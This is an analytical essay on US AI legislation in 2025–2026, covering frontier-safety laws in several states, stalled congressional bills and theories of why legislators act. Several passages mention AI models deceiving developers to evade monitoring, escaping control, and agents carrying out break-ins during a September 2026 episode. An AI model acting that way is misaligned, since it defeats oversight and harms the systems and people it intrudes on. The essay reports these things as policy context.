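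The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes losses that build up across many small ones, however large the total.

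SB 53 lost several provisions on its way through the legislature. After the Assembly committee first approved it, and in response to opponents' concerns, legislators:

- dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million a year to $500 million;
- withdrew the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers;
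- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers.

SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer kinds of incidents than SB 1047 would have. If someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) or the developer loses control of a model, SB 53 requires a report only if the event results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required one if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Although SB 53 was written to prevent future disasters, it requires a report before anyone is harmed in only one case, when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

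LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the final Senate vote as 29 to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the Senate 37 to 0. The concessions therefore did not visibly increase support among senators, though a stronger bill might have lost more votes in the final count. The concessions seem to have mattered more to the governor, who signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

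Newsom's stated objection to singling out the largest models does not explain why he signed SB 53 and vetoed the earlier bill, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its revenue test confines its main duties to even fewer companies. The expert report may have changed his mind about thresholds, but a simpler explanation is that SB 53 required much less of developers. His objection still has some force. The staff analysis notes that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to make a model capable of catastrophic harm, and such a model could fall below the threshold. The law addresses this only by having the state's technology department recommend new definitions each year from 2027.

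### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the summer of 2025. The bill applied to models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This was essentially the same test as in SB 1047, and like SB 1047, the bill would have barred developers from releasing unsafe models.

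Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it early the next year, and Hochul used that practice. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes her opening offer as a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then got some of their text restored. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

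The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing costs, which Hochul replaced with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. That threshold could exempt a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little, as well as some Chinese developers with lower revenue. In return, the sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The duty to report begins once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Bores said the result proved that AI safety rules could go further than SB 53.

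Hochul signed the promised amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists two other differences from California. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write further rules, a power California's agency lacks, and large developers must pay for that office. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

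### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois required the outside audits that California had dropped. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), a post by the software vendor Airia. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ABC7 Chicago reported in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

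According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

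An audit under this law checks whether the company has substantially done what the Act requires, which is mainly to write and follow its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood during passage, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but lets the developer set its own risk thresholds. A clean audit could therefore show that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework was adequate for safety. The audit would still be an improvement on California's system, which doesn't require an outsider to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

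Illinois legislators also made concessions. They moved the effective date of the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens cannot sue under the Act, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which have the same limits as New York's.

### What the states gave up

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
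|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No; the legislature's version had one | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
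| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main duties begin | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

All three laws passed before any frontier model had caused a catastrophe, so they do not fit the claim that legislatures wait for a visible disaster. The legislatures were not especially slow, either. SB 1047 passed the California legislature in less than seven months, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act took 11 months. Even counting from SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's signature, California took 600 days, whereas the DEFIANCE Act has been before Congress for well over a thousand.

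In both California and New York, legislators passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The law lost most of its force afterward, when the governor blocked the bill or had it rewritten. The claim that legislatures are slow to act on long-term risks therefore describes these two states poorly.

Newsom's record on chatbots is evidence against the idea that laws are weaker when a harm has no identifiable victim. He signed SB 243 and vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act, though both concerned identifiable children, just as he had signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. Both times he vetoed the bill that could have kept a product from some or all of its users and signed the one that required disclosures and procedures. The burden on companies explains both choices better than whether anyone could name a victim.

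The later laws were also easy to pass and to comply with. New York and Illinois could copy most of their text from California's. Latham & Watkins expect companies' existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" to satisfy the Illinois law until the audits begin. Anthropic, a frontier developer, had supported SB 53. Federal inaction gave states a further reason to act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom emphasised the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed the bill.

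### Rival bills in Congress

By September 2026 members of Congress had several frontier safety proposals to choose from, and they disagreed about who should hold power over the models. The broadest was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that it would require large developers to publish frameworks similar to those in the state laws, including information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill would make the Commerce Department responsible for AI safety, an arrangement Trahan preferred to leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

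The FRONTIER Act would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. That would probably suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted, and could delay the start of the Illinois audits. Some safety advocates and Democrats opposed the bill for this reason. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, nevertheless cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

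Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who also wrote the GUARD Act on companion chatbots, proposed a bill that would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". President Trump had signed an executive order in June that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A statute could make such testing last longer, since a president can withdraw an executive order at any time.

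Two other proposals concerned a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. The one from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require a switch in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch, with no government role. His idea closely resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, one of the provisions California abandoned after the veto. A kill-switch requirement is among the easiest safety rules to explain to voters, but a switch is useful only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to use it.

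Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went furthest, with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill they had not yet released. It built on one the two had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

### The alarm of September 2026

In the second week of September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products posed an existential risk. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also voiced support, according to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, a former chief of staff to President Obama, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way.

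The warnings came as the companies disclosed break-ins by their models. In a letter reported by Solender, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" and asked for a vote on the testing bill. They wrote that the incidents had removed any lingering doubt that AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". California's definition of a reportable incident, already in force, would probably not have covered a break-in that injured nobody unless the model had also deceived its developer to avoid monitoring.

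Republican leaders were not persuaded. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". He argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He also signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which was about to begin and would last until after the election. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt it. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

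Other senators had more practical doubts. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote in the time left. Rick Scott of Florida listed Congress's unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to devise its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September.

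Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy planned to bypass the usual process by seeking unanimous consent for his kill switch bill on 16 September, because he thought a larger AI bill would be "impossible" before the election. Republicans objected to and stopped two AI safety bills that month, including Mark Warner's, and no kill switch requirement became law before the election.

The talks on a larger bill also failed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that negotiations between Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had already opposed preempting state laws with a weak federal standard, and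 she wanted independent testing. The alarm led to a voluntary accord instead of a statute, which was closer to the self-regulation that Johnson favoured.

Warner had predicted this, saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender's examples of recent bipartisan lawmaking fit that rule. Congress passed large infrastructure and semiconductor bills, and its first major gun safety law in decades, in the two years after the pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol. The events of September came close to such a moment, with frightening warnings and real break-ins, but no senator could point to anyone a rogue agent had killed or injured.

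Still, the events of September are weak evidence that a victim would have made the difference. The DEFIANCE Act addressed a harm with famous victims, and it stalled in the same House. The alarm also came less than two months before an election, when the president was opposed, there was no agreed text, and a dispute over state laws was unresolved. Any one of these could have stopped a bill. The episode does show that attention was not enough. AI risk dominated the news, the heads of the leading companies were asking for restraint, and members of both parties had bills ready, yet neither chamber passed one before the election.

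Bills still pending will lapse in early January 2027, when control of Congress is due to change. Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party retakes the House. New leaders could schedule the votes that Johnson and Thune did not, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

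## What happened to harms spread thinly over many people?

Legislatures have mostly given up on broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, although employers, landlords and lenders already use software to screen people. They have been more willing to act on some other harms that AI spreads over many people, including insurers' refusals to pay for care, personalised prices and the effect of data centres on power bills. The difference is partly due to how much the affected people can find out about each harm.

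### What a rejected applicant can find out

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a large employer in a year, 5,000 from each of two equally qualified groups. Recruiters used to invite 20% of each group to an interview. With a new screening tool, the employer still invites 20% of the first group but only 16% of the second, so the second group gets 800 interviews instead of 1,000.

Because of the tool, 200 people missed out on an interview. The employer turned down 4,200 people from the second group, and recruiters would have turned down about 4,000 of them anyway. Even a rejected applicant who knew these figures would face odds of 20 to 1 against being one of the 200. She sees only a form email, much like the ones applicants received before the tool existed. If she applies to ten such employers, she can expect 1.6 interviews instead of 2, and she would probably attribute the difference to bad luck.

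Applicants would not learn much by comparing their results either. With 100 applicants from each group, the tool would invite about 20 from one and 16 from the other, a gap that chance often produces. With 5,000 from each, chance would almost never produce the same four-percentage-point gap, but only the employer or the software vendor has the records to check.

A worker who loses her job may not be able to tell whether AI was the cause, because the company may have adopted AI in the same year it lost customers or cut costs for other reasons.

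Few of these people become known through lawsuits. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) collected 559 federal court opinions, issued up to April 2026, in which AI was central to a dispute. Of these, 217 concerned the use of AI in the legal process, such as court filings written by a chatbot, and 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 22 concerned discrimination. That is about 6% of the opinions when the 217 are excluded, compared with about 15% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The search could have missed hiring cases in which the judge referred only to an "algorithm", so the true gap may be smaller.

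Yu and Hutson attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of proving that a company meant to discriminate. Constitutional claims require that proof, but the main federal law on job discrimination also allows claims based on unequal results alone. Plaintiffs who bring those claims need statistics that they seldom have. Small individual losses are also hard to combine into a class action. Some plaintiffs do get to court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that software used by many employers is biased against people over 40.

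Privacy cases suggest that the law matters as well as visibility. A company can scan someone's face without the person noticing, and most people lose little by it. Yet the study found 43 opinions on data protection, about twice as many as on discrimination, although the incident database has only about half as many entries on privacy and security as on discrimination. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but the difference is likely because Illinois lets individuals sue over the misuse of their biometric data, and plaintiffs have done so repeatedly.

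### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law tried to get around the applicant's ignorance by making companies look for bias themselves. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out its terms. Companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those using a system to make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to, were expected to:

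- run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact;
- review each system every year for discrimination;
- tell people that the system was helping to decide about them;
- let them correct wrong data and appeal, to a human if feasible.

A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general. In the invented example, the employer would have had to examine the results for all 10,000 applicants, which would have made the gap obvious.

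Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024, 37 days after senators introduced it on 10 April. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addressed a harm with well-known victims, took more than three times as long on its second attempt.

Polis signed the bill "with reservations" after industry groups had urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he had told reporters he was comfortable with the bill because its duties would not start for some time, which left time to improve it. The late start date, February 2026, therefore helped the bill become law. It also gave opponents nearly two years when companies could calculate what the law would cost them, but no resident had yet used it to challenge a decision.

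Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis put the law back on the agenda that August, in a special session called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counts four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. The sponsors thought they had a deal on the Sunday evening, but it had collapsed by the next morning. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes the collapse to opposition from business and technology leaders. Legislators instead moved the start date to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that nearly all the votes against the delay came from Democrats who wanted to keep the law on schedule. One of them, Representative Brianna Titone, said the big technology companies "do not want any liability".

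The final rewrite, SB 189, met little resistance. Polis had assembled a working group from technology companies, other businesses, labour and the legal profession, and the group's framework became the bill. The bill passed in under two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The stronger 2024 bill had passed the House by only 41 to 22. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new bill and wrote the 2024 law, said that "everybody lost and everybody won". A coalition of labour and consumer groups called the new bill "a good first step".

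SB 189 removed the duty to take care against algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026) reports that the bill also dropped the risk management programme and the evaluations of high-risk systems. The remaining provisions mostly give rights to individuals. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must give notice that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

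With these rights, the applicant in the example would learn that software helped to reject her, which she could not have known before, but she would not learn about the four-point gap. Even a careful reviewer of one application cannot see a pattern across thousands, and the revised law no longer requires the company to look for one. Companies remain liable under the state's older anti-discrimination laws, but someone has to find the discrimination first.

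Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and consumer rights, and usually must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 more months. EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

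The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it again, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### The wider retreat, and laws on AI at work

Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators moved to narrower bills. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, found that bills covering many uses of AI had become rarer and that at least eight states were considering a right to appeal automated decisions.

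Legislatures have mostly regulated procedure and disclosure in employment. California's new ban on leaving firing and discipline decisions to AI alone does not limit how many people a company may replace with AI. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI was involved in large layoffs in the formal notices that precede them, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). These disclosures could make some AI-related job losses visible for the first time, though the public will depend on each employer's account of its reasons.

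State AI committees paid attention to bias, so ignorance of it does not explain the retreat. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the published reports of 18 such committees, which governors or legislatures had set up to advise them. It recorded every risk each report mentioned and compared the results with a database of risks drawn from 65 research documents. Eleven of the 18 reports mentioned unfair discrimination, about the same share as in the research. Half mentioned systems that perform worse for some groups, compared with 17% of the research documents. No report discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, and no more than three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. If attention in these committees had decided what became law, bias bills would have fared much better than frontier safety bills.

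The researchers also concluded that the reports framed harms as individual rather than systemic. When committees discussed biased software, they tended to recommend risk assessments of the model. They gave little attention to how a state should define bias, or to what it should do when the data reflect old inequalities in housing, finance or policing. This is the researchers' interpretation and isn't based on a count, but Colorado's SB 189 fits it well. The bill removed even the assessments and kept the individual's right to an explanation and a review.

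The committees' sources of advice may have contributed. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. The reports also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. Most of them date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not reflect what state officials think now.

### Insurance denials, personalised prices and power bills

Legislatures sometimes act on costs spread over many people, as they have on three other subjects. In each, the people affected have something to compare the outcome with and a company to complain about.

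| Cost | What does a person see? | What can they compare it with? | Whom can they blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | A rejection | Almost nothing; other applicants' results are private | Unclear: the employer, the vendor or their own application |
| Insurer's AI-assisted denial | A refusal to pay for a particular treatment | Their doctor's recommendation | The insurer |
| Personalised price | A price | The price another shopper gets | The seller |
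| Data centre | A power bill, and sometimes a large building nearby | Earlier bills; the area before construction | The utility or the data centre's owner |

By Brennen's count, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026. Colorado passed one in the same session as SB 189. The Colorado law sets requirements for AI in utilisation review, the process by which an insurer decides whether a treatment is necessary, according to *Summary of Legislation 2026 Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026). A patient may not know that software contributed to a denial, but she knows which treatment the insurer refused, and her doctor can explain why she needs it. She can take a clear complaint to a legislator without anyone first analysing thousands of claims.

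Prices are harder to judge, since a shopper who sees only one price cannot tell that a seller has raised it for her. The practice becomes obvious when two people compare prices for the same product at the same moment. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say pricing is probably the fastest-growing subject of state AI bills. Some bills distinguish dynamic pricing, which follows demand, from surveillance pricing, which uses data about the individual customer. New York passed a law in 2025 that requires sellers to disclose data-driven pricing, and a retail trade group challenged it on free-speech grounds. Connecticut and Nebraska passed laws on AI-enabled pricing in 2026.

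Data centres have prompted the most legislation of the three. Brennen writes that for about 15 years state laws on them did little except grant tax breaks. In 2026 Washington and Maine cut back some of those breaks. Oklahoma told utilities to create special rates so that very large customers pay their fair share of costs. Alabama's utility regulator will review contracts with such customers, and Idaho restricted the sources of water that data centres can buy for cooling. Dozens of cities have paused construction. The Maine and New York legislatures also passed moratoria, but Maine's was vetoed and New York's was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in early July.

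A household cannot calculate how much of its power bill is due to AI. But utilities already divide their costs among classes of customer, so legislators could change data centres' share without first proving how much they had added to any one bill. Data centres also impose a local cost, which falls much more heavily on the people living nearby and may explain the moratoria better than the diffuse cost does.

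Colorado's 2026 session shows that a noticeable cost does not always lead to a law. Legislators indefinitely postponed two bills on large data centres, one to regulate them and one to give them a 20-year tax exemption. They passed a bill against using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages, but Polis vetoed it. Like the 2024 discrimination law, that bill would have affected employers and sellers across much of the economy. The health insurance law, which he did not veto, mainly affected insurers and mental health providers.

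## Why would legislators act sooner on harms that voters can see?

Political scientists often explain legislators' behavior by assuming that they want above all to win re-election. This is too simple, since some legislators have spent years on AI bills that were unlikely to win them many votes, but the assumption gives definite answers about which bills are worth a legislator's time. Suppose a state senator is up for re-election in two years and has enough staff to push only one AI bill through the legislature. One bill would punish people who publish intimate deepfakes and make websites remove the images. The other would make frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks and keep dangerous ones off the market.

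### Credit, traceability and blame

The classic account of how legislators court voters is Mayhew's *Congress* (1974, excerpted in 2010). Mayhew argued that members of Congress advertise their names, claim credit and take positions. A member claims credit by leading people to believe that she personally caused the government to do something they wanted. This works best for a benefit that goes to a particular person, group or district, such as a dam, and works badly for large matters. If a member claims responsibility for a bill to curb inflation, hardly anyone will believe her, because Congress has 535 members and voters have no easy way to check who did what.

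Neither AI bill is much like a dam, since both would protect everyone in the state. But the deepfake bill comes closer, because its sponsor can appear with a girl from her district and describe the image that a website had to take down. The sponsor of the frontier bill can only say that a disaster has not happened, and voters cannot tell whether the law prevented it or it was never coming. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that survey respondents believed and liked legislators' claims of credit but that the public was barely aware of such claims. This low awareness probably favors the deepfake bill too, since reporters can build a story around a named victim.

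Position taking means publicly stating a judgement that voters or other political actors will like, even if nothing results from it. Mayhew thought that introducing a bill was probably closer to taking a position than to claiming credit, and he noted that co-sponsoring one can attract more attention than voting. In 1973, seventy-six senators backed a measure to deny the Soviet Union trade concessions until it let Jews emigrate without paying high fees. One senator explained that signing offended nobody, while refusing to sign might. The same reasoning applies to intimate deepfakes, which almost no voter defends. It may also explain why a popular bill can stall. A senator who has co-sponsored the DEFIANCE Act has already shown voters her position, and she gains only a little more if the House passes it.

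R. Douglas Arnold, another political scientist, asked when voters connect what happens to them with what their representative did. According to *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), a blog's summary of his 1990 book *The Logic of Congressional Action*, a voter has to notice an effect, trace it to a government action, and then trace that action to something her representative did, such as a vote. Arnold called this traceability. People are more likely to notice an effect if it is large, comes soon and also hits others they know. An "instigator" can also help by showing people what they have at stake, as Ralph Nader did for consumer products. Megan Garcia did this for companion chatbots when she sued over her son's death, but rejected job applicants have had no one as effective.

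Voters can easily trace the benefit of the senator's deepfake bill to its sponsor. A victim asks a website to remove an image, the website complies, and the sponsor's name is on the law. The frontier bill's costs are easier to trace than its benefits, because a developer can announce that it is moving jobs elsewhere and blame the law and its sponsor. In *The Politics of Reforming Social Security*, Arnold (1998) found the same imbalance in proposals to have American workers save in advance for their own state pensions. Arnold wrote that these plans would have imposed costs at once and delivered benefits decades later, so politicians could expect blame for the costs and little credit for the benefits, even if the benefits were larger in total.

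The pension system also shows that a close deadline can make legislators act. Congress agreed on a painful rescue in 1983, only a few months before the system's trust fund would have run out. In 1992 the next shortfall was 44 years away, and Congress did nothing. Arnold (2015), in *Politics at the Precipice*, estimated that modest repairs two decades earlier would have been roughly half as expensive as those needed by 2015. He expected Congress to act when the money was about to run out, because tens of millions of pensioners would otherwise lose almost a quarter of their benefits. Nobody can forecast the date of an AI catastrophe the way actuaries forecast when a trust fund will run out. Legislators therefore have no deadline for passing a frontier AI bill, and they might not know they have waited too long until the disaster happens.

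Legislators can also weaken traceability on purpose. They can phase in a cost, put it in a large package with things voters like, or leave the unpopular decision to an agency. Congress raised the payroll tax for pensions from 2% to 12.4% in 20 steps over 55 years. The late start dates in Colorado's discrimination law and Illinois's audit rules have a similar effect, since the legislators who voted for them may have faced an election before companies felt the costs. Keeping a bill off the floor makes inaction harder to trace. If the House never votes on the DEFIANCE Act, a challenger has no vote to hold against an individual member, however angry the victims are.

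Under Arnold's theory, legislators may still act on some risks that voters have yet to notice, because they consider how their vote might look if an opponent publicised it in a future campaign. When a bill's aim is popular, voters may see a vote against it as opposition to that aim, even if the bill would not work. This could help explain why frontier safety bills that reached the floor of state legislatures passed by wide margins.

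Fear of blame may matter more to legislators than hope of credit. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians can avoid blame by keeping a difficult subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, or abandoning an unpopular position to join the winning side. Joining the winning side is the easy choice on the deepfake bill, because a senator who blocks it may have to explain herself to a victim on television.

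On the frontier bill, the senator could face blame whichever way she votes. If she supports it and a developer leaves the state, her opponent can use that in the next election. If she opposes it and a catastrophe follows, the blame could be far greater, but it may come after she has left office and would be shared among many people. By Weaver's argument, she therefore has reason to delay unless the danger seems close. The argument applies more strongly to governors, who sign or veto bills alone, than to the 120 members of California's legislature. That may be one reason legislators in California and New York passed strict frontier bills that their governors then stopped or rewrote.

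Regulators face a similar imbalance. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982) gives an example from a book edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. An official at the Food and Drug Administration sees a drug that causes birth defects, as thalidomide did, as a catastrophe. The official does not see the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved the same way, because nobody can say for certain who they were. Fear of visible victims makes the FDA more cautious. A legislature deciding whether to regulate frontier models may have the opposite bias, because the companies' losses are the first to be visible.

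### Scarce attention

The theories so far address how a legislator chooses between bills, but not when that choice will arise. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who made US health and transport policy, describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that flow largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on solutions that may have no immediate use, and elections or changes in public mood alter what is politically possible. A policy window opens briefly when the three streams come together. Advocates who have spent years on a proposal then try to present it as a solution to the problem that is getting attention.

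If Kingdon is right, how fast a law passes depends heavily on work done before the event. The FCC could rule on cloned voices 18 days after the Biden robocall because it already had a statute and an open inquiry. In September 2026 senators were alarmed about frontier AI but had no agreed text, and the pre-election window closed. On Kingdon's account, proposals survive a closed window and can be taken up when another opens, so a proposal can succeed quickly after being refused or long delayed.

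Election results, as well as victims, can prompt legislators to act. Mayhew recounts how the first federal minimum wage bill got stuck in a House committee in 1937 and stayed there until two Senate candidates who supported it won their primaries in Florida and Alabama. House members then rushed to sign a petition to bring the bill to the floor, and the petition soon had the 218 signatures it needed. Mayhew says they signed because the primaries had shown that the issue won votes.

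In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as events that can suddenly open policy windows. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that such an event has more influence when an organised group is ready to use it. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 helped end a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

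Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal a larger danger, so an AI agent's break-in could qualify even if nobody dies. Its effect would depend on whether the public sees it as a warning or a technical fault. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel where Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo said that the biggest shock does not always bring regulation. He thought timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also mattered. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that harm to children is often hard to spot and its causes are hard to prove. He said that with social media, whistleblowers and internal studies were needed to produce enough evidence for action.

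On Birkland's account, legislators are therefore slower to act on harms that build up gradually. Biased hiring software may affect thousands of people without any single event that brings it to public attention. When a harm does cause such an event, bills would follow soon afterwards and address what happened in that case. Once news coverage fades, further action would depend on whether victims' families, experts or campaigners are organised enough to keep asking for it.

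In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm and assumes that society can solve it quickly. People then learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and many become discouraged or bored. Attention moves to another problem, although agencies and programmes created while interest was high often survive. Downs thought this cycle was most likely when only a minority suffers from a problem and the arrangements behind it benefit many other people, a description that fits companion chatbots well.

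Downs's cycle implies that legislators will make their strictest promises early and be more willing to retreat once the public has seen the costs. A law passed at the height of attention can still have lasting effects if it creates an office with staff and powers. New York's office for frontier developers could last, though legislators created it without a catastrophe. A law that takes effect years after it passes is easier to weaken, because companies will still be watching it after most voters have forgotten it.

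### Who organises, and Wilson's four kinds of politics

Companies can keep watching because each has a lot of money at stake. Mancur Olson explained why this matters in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost five developers $50 million a year each and would be worth $10 a year to each of 50 million people. The public would gain $500 million a year and the developers would lose $250 million. But each developer has good reason to spend several million dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to defend $10. Everyone would also get the protection whether or not they helped win it, so each person can leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

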